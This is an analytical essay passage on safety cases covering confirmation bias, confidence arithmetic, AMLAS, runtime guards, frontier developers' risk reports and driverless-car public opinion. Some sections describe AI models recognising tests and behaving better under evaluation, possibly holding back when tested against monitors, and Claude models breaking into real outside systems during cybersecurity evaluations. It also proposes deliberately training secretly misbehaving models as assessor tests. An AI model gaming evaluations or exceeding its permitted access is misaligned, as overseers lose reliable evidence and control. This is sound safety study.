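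The bias is probably worst when engineers write the safety case late. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice. Tim Kelly of the University of York had earlier called a safety case written after the design is final an "apologetic safety case". Fixing a serious flaw at that stage would require an expensive redesign, so engineers write something like "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...".

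Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is *unsafe*. On the Nimrod, they would have started from a fire in flight and looked for ways fuel could reach something hot. To do that, they would have had to trace every place where fuel could escape and every hot surface nearby, including a valve and a duct that were working perfectly. Thirty years of successful flying would not have ruled out such a fire. A search that finds no danger is good evidence of safety if it would probably have found one that existed.

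Engineers can record this kind of search in an assurance case, and the defeaters in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, are meant to encourage it. Leveson's objection is therefore strongest against cases whose writers were never asked to look for problems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject some criticisms of safety cases for wrongly assuming that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

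It is less clear whether safety cases suffer more from confirmation bias than other methods do. On an engineers' mailing list in 2014, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the problem is so big, the engineers who approve civil aircraft on the regulator's behalf "don't suffer from it in spades". A message in a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, mentions companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and its writer sees no systematic bias in how assessors treat that material. Both messages rely on experienced people's impressions rather than measurements. The Boeing 737 MAX has since provided a counterexample to what Ladkin implied. The people who certified it under the older system also accepted a convenient assumption about pilots, so bias may well be common to both methods.

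### Twenty claims at 95%

An assessor might try to calculate how confident to be in a whole safety case. Suppose the case rests on twenty claims, all of which must be true, and she is 95% confident in each. If her doubts are independent, the chance that all twenty claims are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If no two claims can be false together, the twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%, which leaves her no confidence in the case. If the claims are either all true or all false, she can stay 95% confident.

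She will rarely know which of these is closest to the truth, and unless she does, she cannot guarantee anything. A real case has many more than twenty claims, so the first two calculations give very low figures even for systems that experienced engineers are right to accept. Researchers have therefore proposed more sophisticated calculations.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, examined twelve. They reproduced the inventors' own worked examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers still made sense. One technique gives each claim separate scores for support, for evidence against it, and for uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that engineers had dealt with 21 hazards:

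| Version of the argument | Support for the claim that all hazards are under control |
|---|---|
| Good evidence on every hazard | 0.80 |
| Strong evidence *against* the claim about one hazard | 0.77 |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.08 |

The bad result hardly mattered until somebody reorganised the list, even though reorganising it did not change the system. The middle row is more dangerous because H73 was also one hazard on a long list.

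In another technique, engineers who have eliminated two hazards state how confident they are that there are no others. When Graydon and Holloway cut that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A questionnaire-based technique could produce very high confidence in a list of hazards drawn up by one incompetent engineer and checked by another. One of its questions was whether there was information on the staff's competence, and ample evidence of their incompetence would justify answering yes.

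Graydon and Holloway found such counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. The other three had no worked example they could suitably alter. A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often. They accepted that an imperfect calculation might still beat unaided judgement, but found no good evidence that any of the twelve does. They concluded that nobody should rely on one to decide whether a critical system goes into service.

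### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these absurd results come from doing arithmetic on bad arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors may calculate confidence only after they have investigated the recorded doubts and checked that the argument is sound, meaning that its steps are valid and its premises true. Strong evidence that one hazard is not under control would leave the claim about that hazard unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, so assessors would not calculate an average that the other twenty hazards could raise. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2022 that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

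In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because these methods always give very low results and take little account of how the argument works. They now consider what each claim contributes. If the claims deal with separate parts of the risk, assessors average the confidences, weighted by the size of each part. For example, twenty claims that cover equal parts of the risk, each with 95% confidence, give 95% confidence overall.

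An assessor needs to know both how much of the total risk a team has probably dealt with and how likely it is that the team has dealt with every hazard. If a team is 95% confident that it has dealt with each of twenty equal hazards, it has probably dealt with about 95% of the risk. But if its doubts are independent, the chance that it has dealt with all twenty is only 36%, and one neglected hazard was enough to destroy the RAF Nimrod XV230.

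If two claims independently support the same conclusion, the new method multiplies the doubts about them. Suppose that testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. The chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, so their combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the engineers' confidence that the two methods are independent, say 90%, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although they take it to show that a second method adds little when its independence is doubtful. The formula can therefore lower confidence when a team does extra work, even though the engineers would still have the test results if the analysis merely repeated them.

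Their most useful formula may be a simpler one, which allows for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong:

overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a system will fail once in a million uses if its safety case is sound and once in a thousand if the case is mistaken, and assessors are 99% sure that it is sound. The overall risk is then about eleven failures in a million uses, ten of which come from the 1% chance that the case is mistaken. Collecting more evidence for the one-in-a-million figure would barely reduce this risk, so the assessors should look for mistakes in the case instead.

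Checking soundness first is a good defence against misleading averages, but it would not have saved the Nimrod by itself. An argument that relies on a fire suppression system can be valid, and the people who signed it off either believed its premises or never examined them. Someone also needed to check those premises by inspecting the bay.

### What researchers have tested

There is very little empirical evidence on whether a written safety argument adds justified confidence. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence in favour of regulation through safety cases, though Habli and colleagues fairly point out that most other safety activities have not been shown to be worthwhile either. As late as 2018, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* reported that little was known even about safety experts' opinions of assurance cases.

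Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical studies of the techniques they examined. In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students judged on a five-point scale how strongly sets of premises supported a conclusion. When students judged the same example twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The answers from the technique being tested differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 points, so it predicted a student's judgement about as well as the student's own earlier answer did. However, Cyra and Górski used the same answers to set up the technique and to test it. Agreement between the technique and the students also does not show that either was right.

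In the other study, Nair and colleagues presented a technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. People tend to be polite about a presentation they have just watched, and none of these experts had seen the technique succeed or fail on a system whose safety was known.

Both studies concern ways of scoring an argument. Neither compared people who had a written argument with people who had only the evidence, or counted the faults each group found. In interviews by Diemert and colleagues, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, practitioners also doubted that a careful assessment could be "reduced to a number".

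### Cases that language models write or review

Language models can now draft a safety case quickly, which removes much of the cost that Haddon-Cave complained about but not the cause of the errors in the Nimrod safety case. A model that drafted the case from the same documents would probably have repeated the false claim that the bay had a fire suppression system. Kelly warned in 2008 that when all the cases in an industry start to look alike, their authors may have stopped thinking about the particular system, and models that learn from existing cases could easily make this worse.

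Language models look more promising as reviewers. QinetiQ's staff approved reports they had not read, whereas a model can read every page. It could have listed the hazards still marked "open", or compared the claim of one leak in a million hours with the maintenance records. But a model could also raise so many trivial doubts that people stop reading them. If the same model drafted the case, it may repeat its mistakes when reviewing it.

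Research has not yet settled how this balances out, and no one has tried Bloomfield's idea of testing reviewers with faulty output. Until someone does, a well-written safety case is weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be, because a team can now produce one without understanding its system.

### What a clinician needs from the case

A safety case can also be sound and still not help the person who has to act. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) imagine Clara, a hospital doctor seeing her last patient of a long shift. The patient, Peter, has type 2 diabetes and chest pain, and Clara fears that he is about to have a heart attack. The hospital's new AI system does not predict one in the next three months. Tired and frustrated by the disagreement, she prescribes a standard treatment and lets him leave.

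If the system has a safety case that concludes it is acceptably safe, Kaas and Habli treat that conclusion as a factual claim that the system meets certain requirements. Whoever set those requirements had already made the value judgement, for example by deciding how many missed heart attacks were tolerable. Clara needs to know that number, how often patients like Peter have heart attacks after the system predicts none, and whether the system takes account of the signs that worried her. If it doesn't, its prediction should hardly change her mind. And if the safety case assumes that doctors will overrule the system when they disagree with it, someone must tell her, because she was the safeguard that night.

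Kaas and Habli suggest judging such communication by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which require it to be relevant, true and well supported, no longer or shorter than necessary, and clear. The Nimrod case violated all of them. A single page that met them would be more useful to Clara than the full argument, though whoever wrote the page would need the full argument to know what to include.

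Kaas and Habli also hold that a safety case can give people knowledge, though never certainty. Like Durán and Formanek, they think a reliable process is what justifies a belief. By that standard, to tell whether safety cases justify belief, researchers would have to find out how often their readers reach the right conclusion, not just inspect their logic.

### A trial of the written argument

A trial could test whether a written safety argument adds justified confidence by asking assessors to judge systems whose flaws, if any, are known only to the researchers. Some flaws could come from disguised accident records and others could be planted. Half the systems should be sound, so that assessors could not do well by rejecting everything. All the assessors would receive the same evidence, but one group would also get a checklist, another an assurance case, a third Leveson's instruction to look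 for ways the system could do harm, and a fourth an assurance case drafted by a language model.

The crucial measure is whether the argument affects sound and flawed systems differently. Suppose the results for the first two groups looked like this:

| | Sound systems approved | Flawed systems approved | Approved systems that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Assurance case, if it only persuades | 90% | 60% | 60% |
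| Assurance case, if it informs | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the middle row, assessors are more willing to approve any system, and their approval is slightly weaker evidence that a system is safe. Only the last row would show that assessors had learned something from the written argument that they could not learn from the same evidence with a checklist.

For such a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 50% to 30%, each group would need to complete about 90 reviews of flawed systems. If each assessor reviewed three flawed systems and three sound ones, that would take only about 30 assessors per group, or somewhat more because mistakes by the same person tend to be similar. It would still be difficult to recruit that many qualified assessors and give them enough time to work as they normally do.

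Much of the benefit of safety cases may come from writing them, which an experiment on reading them would not measure. To test the effect of writing, researchers could give several teams the same flawed design, ask only some of them to build a safety case as they develop it, and count how many flaws each team removes. Graydon and Holloway also suggest comparing the confidence that old cases justified with the accidents that followed. Accidents are rare and most cases are confidential, so regulators would have to open their archives, including the cases for systems that never failed.

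## Whether assurance methods work for learned and general-purpose models

Most of the cases in those archives presumably describe systems whose engineers decided how every part should work. Developers of a neural network that looks for strokes don't decide how it distinguishes a stroke from a harmless shadow. They choose the training scans and a training procedure, which adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until most of the network's answers are right. The makers of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, know even less in advance, because their customers will decide what to use it for.

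### Where AI breaks the usual steps

Bloomfield and Rushby divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps. The table applies them to an autopilot and shows where AI causes trouble:

| Step | For an autopilot | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather, and the sensors and how they fail | Nobody knows where people will use a general-purpose model |
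| 2. System requirements | Hold the altitude within a set range | A general-purpose model has no fixed job |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Find dangers, such as the nose dropping without a command | The dangers depend on the job and the place |
| 4. Safety requirements | Allow no single fault to cause a catastrophe | Tolerable failure rates also depend on the job |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | There is no complete list of hazards to check against |
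| 6. Specification | Set out how the autopilot will do its job | Training settles how any learned component works |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Show that the code does what the specification says | The weights have no specification to match |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the other steps justify the safety claim | The case inherits all the gaps above |

The stroke tool is difficult to assure mainly at steps 6 and 7. Its makers can say what it should do, and for which patients, but not how it recognises a stroke. They have to rely on testing it from the outside, which can support only modest claims about failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual tests, including red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), give "very low confidence".

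General-purpose models also disrupt the first five steps. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the dangers of a program depend on the aircraft it helps to fly. A general-purpose model is like flight software without an aircraft, since one hospital might use it to summarise letters and another to suggest drug doses. These models are hardest to assure at step 5, which is also where conventional engineers go wrong most often, since the failures of modern aircraft trace back to it.

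*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes two further practical problems. A supplier may update its model without telling a hospital that uses it, leaving the hospital with evidence about an outdated version. Many AI systems also do tasks with no agreed right answer, so developers can only show that the systems do no worse than the people or software they replace, whose safety was never established.

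Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers work through all eight steps for a range of representative uses, covering everyday harms as well as catastrophes, because a minor harm may become intolerable when millions of people use the same model. They also suggest borrowing the nuclear industry's "design basis events", the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, but admit that it may be difficult to list enough of these for AI. A more ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe" AI, would use a mathematical model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against it. Bloomfield and Rushby say this covers only steps 1, 4 and 7, and omits hazard analysis and requirements validation, which are more likely to go wrong.

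### AMLAS, stage by stage

The most developed method for assuring a learned component with a known job is AMLAS, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The team behind SMIRK, the simulated braking system, followed it. AMLAS replaces the missing specification with an argument about the network's requirements, data, training and tests, and does not try to explain how the network works inside. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety case, and a problem at a late stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

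In the *scoping* stage, engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide how much the learned component must contribute to meeting them. They may allow a stroke-detection tool to miss more strokes if a radiologist reads every scan than if the tool works alone. Under AMLAS, engineers record the assumption that the system's requirements are right, but its justification belongs in the wider safety case.

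The *requirements* stage turns these demands into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians at the crossing" might become a rule that the box the network draws around a person be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain them. The requirements must cover robustness as well as performance, so the network might have to find people in any pose and in a stated range of lighting conditions. Overall accuracy is a poor requirement because it counts all errors equally, even though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30.

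Because a network learns its task from examples, its training data largely serve as its specification. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They criticise a DeepMind kidney-failure prediction model because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, although hospitals would also use it for women. Labels also need checking. In a study cited by Hawkins and colleagues, a model for reading eye scans made 30% fewer errors when the specialists labelling its data resolved their disagreements together instead of taking a majority vote.

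During *learning*, developers record why they chose the type of model and its settings, and test the model on held-out data. People sufficiently independent of the developers then carry out *verification*, using data the developers have never seen. They may also prove properties of the network, but the properties they can prove are often not the ones that matter in practice. For example, a proof that the network gives the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06 provides little evidence of how well it will work in rain.

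The last stage, *deployment*, deals with the errors that remain. The team lists the mistakes it expects and designs the rest of the system to tolerate them, for example by requiring the network to detect a pedestrian in most of several consecutive images. The system must also check that the team's assumptions still hold. If the network was trained for daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets dark. This relies on the driver paying attention, which the Tempe crash showed is risky.

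The method can find faults that average accuracy would hide. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can cause serious harm. The original system recommended a large, sudden change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Guided by AMLAS, the engineers gave the system information about relative changes in dose and penalised large jumps during training, which reduced the rate to 8%. This is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the reduction does not show that patients would do any better.

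AMLAS makes step 7 more disciplined, but the evidence is still largely tests on examples. AMLAS also starts from system requirements that are already defined. This suits the stroke tool well but gives little help to a company whose model might be used in a hospital, a bank or a school.

### Guards

Engineers can also design the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned part. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends adding a simple, separately verified guard that checks the learned part while it runs and moves the system to a safe state when needed.

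Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a fenced volume of air. A neural network flies it, and a guard reads its position from a conventional navigation system and takes over near the boundary. Suppose the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 4), or 50 metres, to stop. Allowing another 20 metres for a one-second delay and 5 for errors in the measured position, the guard must take over at least 75 metres from the boundary. The safety claim then rests on four subclaims:

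- The measured position is accurate to within 5 metres.
- The guard's code is correct and acts within one second.
- The network cannot block or overrule the guard.
- An aircraft that stays inside the boundary will not hurt anyone.

None of these describes how the network works. Engineers can specify and verify the guard in the ordinary way without understanding the network.

The arithmetic also becomes manageable:

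rate of escapes = rate at which the network heads for the boundary × P(guard fails when needed)

If the network steers the aircraft toward the boundary once in 100 hours and the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the aircraft will cross the boundary about once in a million hours. Testers can simulate enough of these cases to measure how often the guard fails, as they can for a reactor's shutdown system.

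But the probability in this formula must apply to the situations in which the network goes wrong, and the guard may also be unusually likely to fail in them. A jammed navigation signal could send the aircraft off course and prevent the guard from detecting the error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that supposedly redundant parts may share software, communications, calibration or power. It also points out that stopping is not always safe, because a robot that freezes while balancing or carrying a load may hurt a person beside it.

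Cars are harder to guard because the guard has to detect what is on the road. If it relies on the network's perception, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. A simple radar brake, like the one Uber switched off in its Volvo before the Tempe crash, avoids this problem, but it acts late and abruptly and does not prevent every kind of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. Better cameras and software could detect danger sooner, but they usually depend on machine learning, so the guard would also contain a learned component that is hard to assure.

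Bloomfield and Rushby propose defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. A nuclear plant has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that brings the plant back when it strays from normal conditions, and a shutdown system that engineers verify most strictly. A car might likewise have an AI driver, a separate AI safety system and a simple emergency brake. The main safety claim rests on the brake, so the AI safety system does not need strong assurance. It has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Designers can also simplify what the protective layers must do, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, where it does not need to recognise cyclists.

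#### Why two models are not a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to assume that two different AI models checking each other will fail independently, because some situations are hard for any model. If failures were independent, two models that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. In San Francisco, for example, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a scene.

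Multiplying two models' failure rates underestimates how often they fail together if their failures overlap even slightly. Suppose each model fails once in 10,000 demands, and 1% of each model's failures happen in situations that defeat both. The two will then fail together at least once in a million demands, which is 100 times as often as the multiplication predicts. The only direct way to rule this out is to test the pair on hundreds of millions of demands, which the multiplication was meant to avoid. A second model probably makes a system safer, but nobody can say by how much.

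A guard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison has to interpret the explanation, so it will usually be another language model, quite possibly one trained on similar text. Guards are more promising where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a conventional program can check whether a proposed schedule breaks any rules, regardless of how the model produced it.

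### From the model to its setting

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is York's attempt to join these pieces. An argument about the model supports one about the system that contains it, which in turn supports one about whether using the system is ethically acceptable. AMLAS supplies the model argument for single-purpose models, while guards and human supervision belong to the system argument.

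One of Habli and colleagues' examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard is that firefighters never hear of a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires it photographs in its area, place each within 200 metres of its true position, and report it within three hours of its start. Because false alarms send crews to the wrong place, the system must produce no more than 52 a month, the average for an existing service. Engineers derive requirements for the network from these figures, so a critic can trace any target in the training data back to the harm it is meant to prevent.

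Some hazards appear only when a model is used as part of a larger system. Standard procedure in intensive care requires nurses to have a written prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the official rule but could delay urgent treatment. Observing how staff work on the ward would reveal this hazard, which testing the model alone would miss.

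At the top level, developers have to argue that benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected, and that no group bears only the risks. Habli and colleagues concede that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. This level is still useful because someone has to write down a judgement that a lower-level target, such as 95% of fires, would conceal.

Habli and colleagues distinguish a general-purpose model's capabilities from the harm they can cause. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon does no harm until someone with the motive and the means obtains the explanation. They would therefore assess safety once someone has chosen a use for the model. But they also want developers to show "with high confidence" that their models do not engage in a few behaviours that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding an ability during tests or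 undermining supervision. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves developers with the claim that is hardest to support. Habli and colleagues say that safety arguments for these models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny.

### What frontier developers claim

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe. A scheme by Clymer and colleagues, which Habli and colleagues adapt, offers four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls would prevent it, it is trustworthy enough not to, or a credible AI adviser vouches for it. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for safety cases, and Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind.

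In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models within a stated scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

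In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating. It argued that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals, and that internal monitoring and security would limit the damage if it did. It also claimed that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this last point is a side-claim. If it is false, much of the evidence for the claim about the model's goals is worth very little. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, therefore covers the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways that people cannot follow, as well as evidence gathered during training.

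Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) provides for external reviews, and some of these have been critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a section in another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR had seen unpublished material and found that the section did not adequately support this claim. Outsiders can rarely read a review like this of an aircraft maker's safety case, although METR has no power to stop a release.

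In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026), Anthropic made the change to account for uncertainty, not because of a failed test, and pointed to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company is "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in ability.

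The same report disclosed that the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous requests had an eleven-month gap that the company did not notice at the time, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Any earlier argument that assumed full screening had the same weakness as the Nimrod safety case, which relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but readers of the earlier arguments had no way to discover it.

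### When a model can recognise a test

Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that security engineers have always assumed that the thing they analyse takes no part in the analysis. A bridge, for example, bears the same load whether or not an inspector is standing on it. The assumption may not hold for AI agents, which can write code, produce the tests for it and explain the results.

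Current models can also often recognise a test, for instance because the scenario looks contrived. Researchers have found models that mention this in their written reasoning, and some that behave better when they identify a scenario as a test. A model may do this because it learned in training that certain kinds of prompts call for caution, without any plan to deceive. The cause makes little difference to the safety case, because either way good behaviour in the test is a poor guide to behaviour in use.

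Suppose a model would do something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 real tasks, and testers give it 10,000 test tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests as in real use, they should see about ten dangerous acts, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose it recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 500 tests are informative, so the testers should expect 0.5 dangerous acts on average, and the chance of seeing none rises to e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. If the model recognises every test, the record will be clean however dangerous the model is, so a clean record scores zero as evidence of safety on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure.

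Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this, because testers do not know what share of the tests the model recognises. METR also raised this concern about the Opus 4.6 report, saying that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the report's assessment of its goals. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. They can also study records of real use, but only once the model is in service. Another option is to look for signs inside the network that it has recognised a test, but this requires some of the understanding that is missing at step 6.

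Controls outside the model, such as monitors, are attractive partly because they could work even if the model had bad intentions. Developers would then argue that a monitor will catch the model whatever it tries. To support this claim, they have to test how well the model can evade the monitor, but a model that recognises the test might not try its hardest, so the results could overstate the monitor's reliability.

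### Can the method be repaired?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that safety cases can work for frontier models but that AI developers use the term while leaving out much of the method. In one published template, for example, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument to connect them. Their main complaint is that frontier developers mostly train a model first and then argue that it is safe because they have not found anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

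Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers identify hazards from the start and act on them, for instance by changing the training so that a model learns less about chemical and biological weapons. This is good advice where engineers understand how a decision affects the result. A model trained without certain documents will plausibly know less about what was in them. But nobody has a comparable account of which training decisions stop a model from misleading its testers, so a developer could document every decision and still have a weak argument.

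Lee and colleagues are also optimistic. They offer templates for claims, arguments and evidence suited to AI, and want software to update a safety case whenever new test results or field data arrive. Updating the case automatically would help a hospital whose supplier keeps changing the model, but it would not make the test results more informative.

Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. One-sided arguments are a familiar worry in older industries, but the problem is more serious for AI because the evidence is weaker. A reader who sees numbered claims and the vocabulary of nuclear engineering may assume the evidence is as strong as it is in that field. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case organises the collection of evidence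 throughout development, but they accept that the current approach could produce "paper safety", documents that merely approve what a company has already decided.

Anthropic also sets the standard it is judged against. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the level of risk depends on what all developers do and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version asks for a "strong argument" but lets the company change the contents at any time, so that "the central principle is trust". That seems to describe the policy accurately. However, the risk reports still give outsiders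 more to dispute than a bare assurance from the company would, as METR's reviews demonstrate.

### What would have to be shown

For a learned component with a defined use, the AMLAS argument would be much stronger if its targets predicted harm. The makers of the sepsis system could state in advance how many dangerous drops in blood pressure they expect among the first thousand patients, and then count them. For a guard, engineers would have to show that it covers the hazards that matter and does not raise so many false alarms that somebody switches it off. They could replay past accidents and near misses through it, including ones its designers had not considered.

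Developers of general-purpose models would have to show that their tests predict behaviour in use. Before a release, they could publish how often they expect the model to do unwanted things, such as claiming to have run a check that it skipped, and let an outside body compare these predictions with a sample of the model's real work. A good match over several releases would be evidence that the tests are informative, at least for behaviour common enough to count, but it would be much weaker evidence that they predict rare and deliberate sabotage.

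To test whether assessors can detect hidden misbehaviour, researchers could train some models to misbehave in secret and act normally whenever they recognise a test, mix them with ordinary models, and ask assessors to find them. If the assessors caught all of 59 such models, they could be 95% confident of missing no more than one in 20 such models. They would also have to clear nearly all of the ordinary models, since assessors who rejected every model would catch all the bad ones too. The result might still not apply to models that have picked up bad aims by accident, because these may look quite different from models that researchers have deliberately corrupted.

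## Whether public trust follows the safety record

Assessors can be persuaded by good evidence because it is their job to read it. Most of the public never sees it, and those who do may not change their minds. Driverless cars are a good test case because researchers have measured both their crashes and public opinion of them for years. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If public trust followed the safety record, it should have risen considerably since 2018, when very few cars drove on public roads without a person at the wheel.

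### The surveys since 2018

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle:

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 63% |
| May 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The 2018 figures come from Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), and those for 2022 and 2023 from Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. InsideEVs reports that in the 2025 survey another 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car. After seven years and many driverless miles, fear was about as common as it had been at the start.

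According to Kelley Blue Book, 15% of respondents said they would trust the car in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the latest rise is only just large enough to be more than chance. The 13-point jump in fear between 2022 and 2023 is much too large to be chance.

Other long-running surveys also show little improvement in attitudes. The share of Americans who told Gallup that driverless vehicles were the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, according to the Miami Herald. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on an annual survey of drivers who know something about automation. It found that these drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars, and had come to prefer and trust systems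 that assist a human driver.

These questions ask about self-driving vehicles in general, not Waymo specifically, so a respondent may be thinking of a Tesla or a car that doesn't exist yet. Only Waymo publishes enough data for anyone to calculate a crash rate, so a person who doubts "self-driving cars" is not necessarily ignoring good evidence about them.

### What people say, choose and demand

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. When asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all", and 7% answered "extremely" or "very".

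In May, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 US citizens whether a passenger today is safer in a driverless car or in one driven by an average person. Of the respondents, 65% chose the average driver and 7% chose the driverless car. If driverless cars became widespread, 34% expected more traffic deaths and injuries and 21% expected fewer. Opinion may have shifted, since 42% expected more in an earlier YouGov survey with slightly different wording.

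People who live among the cars are not much more impressed by their safety. LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey, questioned 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. They rated each form of transport separately for two kinds of danger:

| Share calling it "safe" or "very safe" | From accidents or injuries | From harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis such as Waymo | 9% | 23% |
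| Uber or Lyft with a driver | 12% | 17% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |

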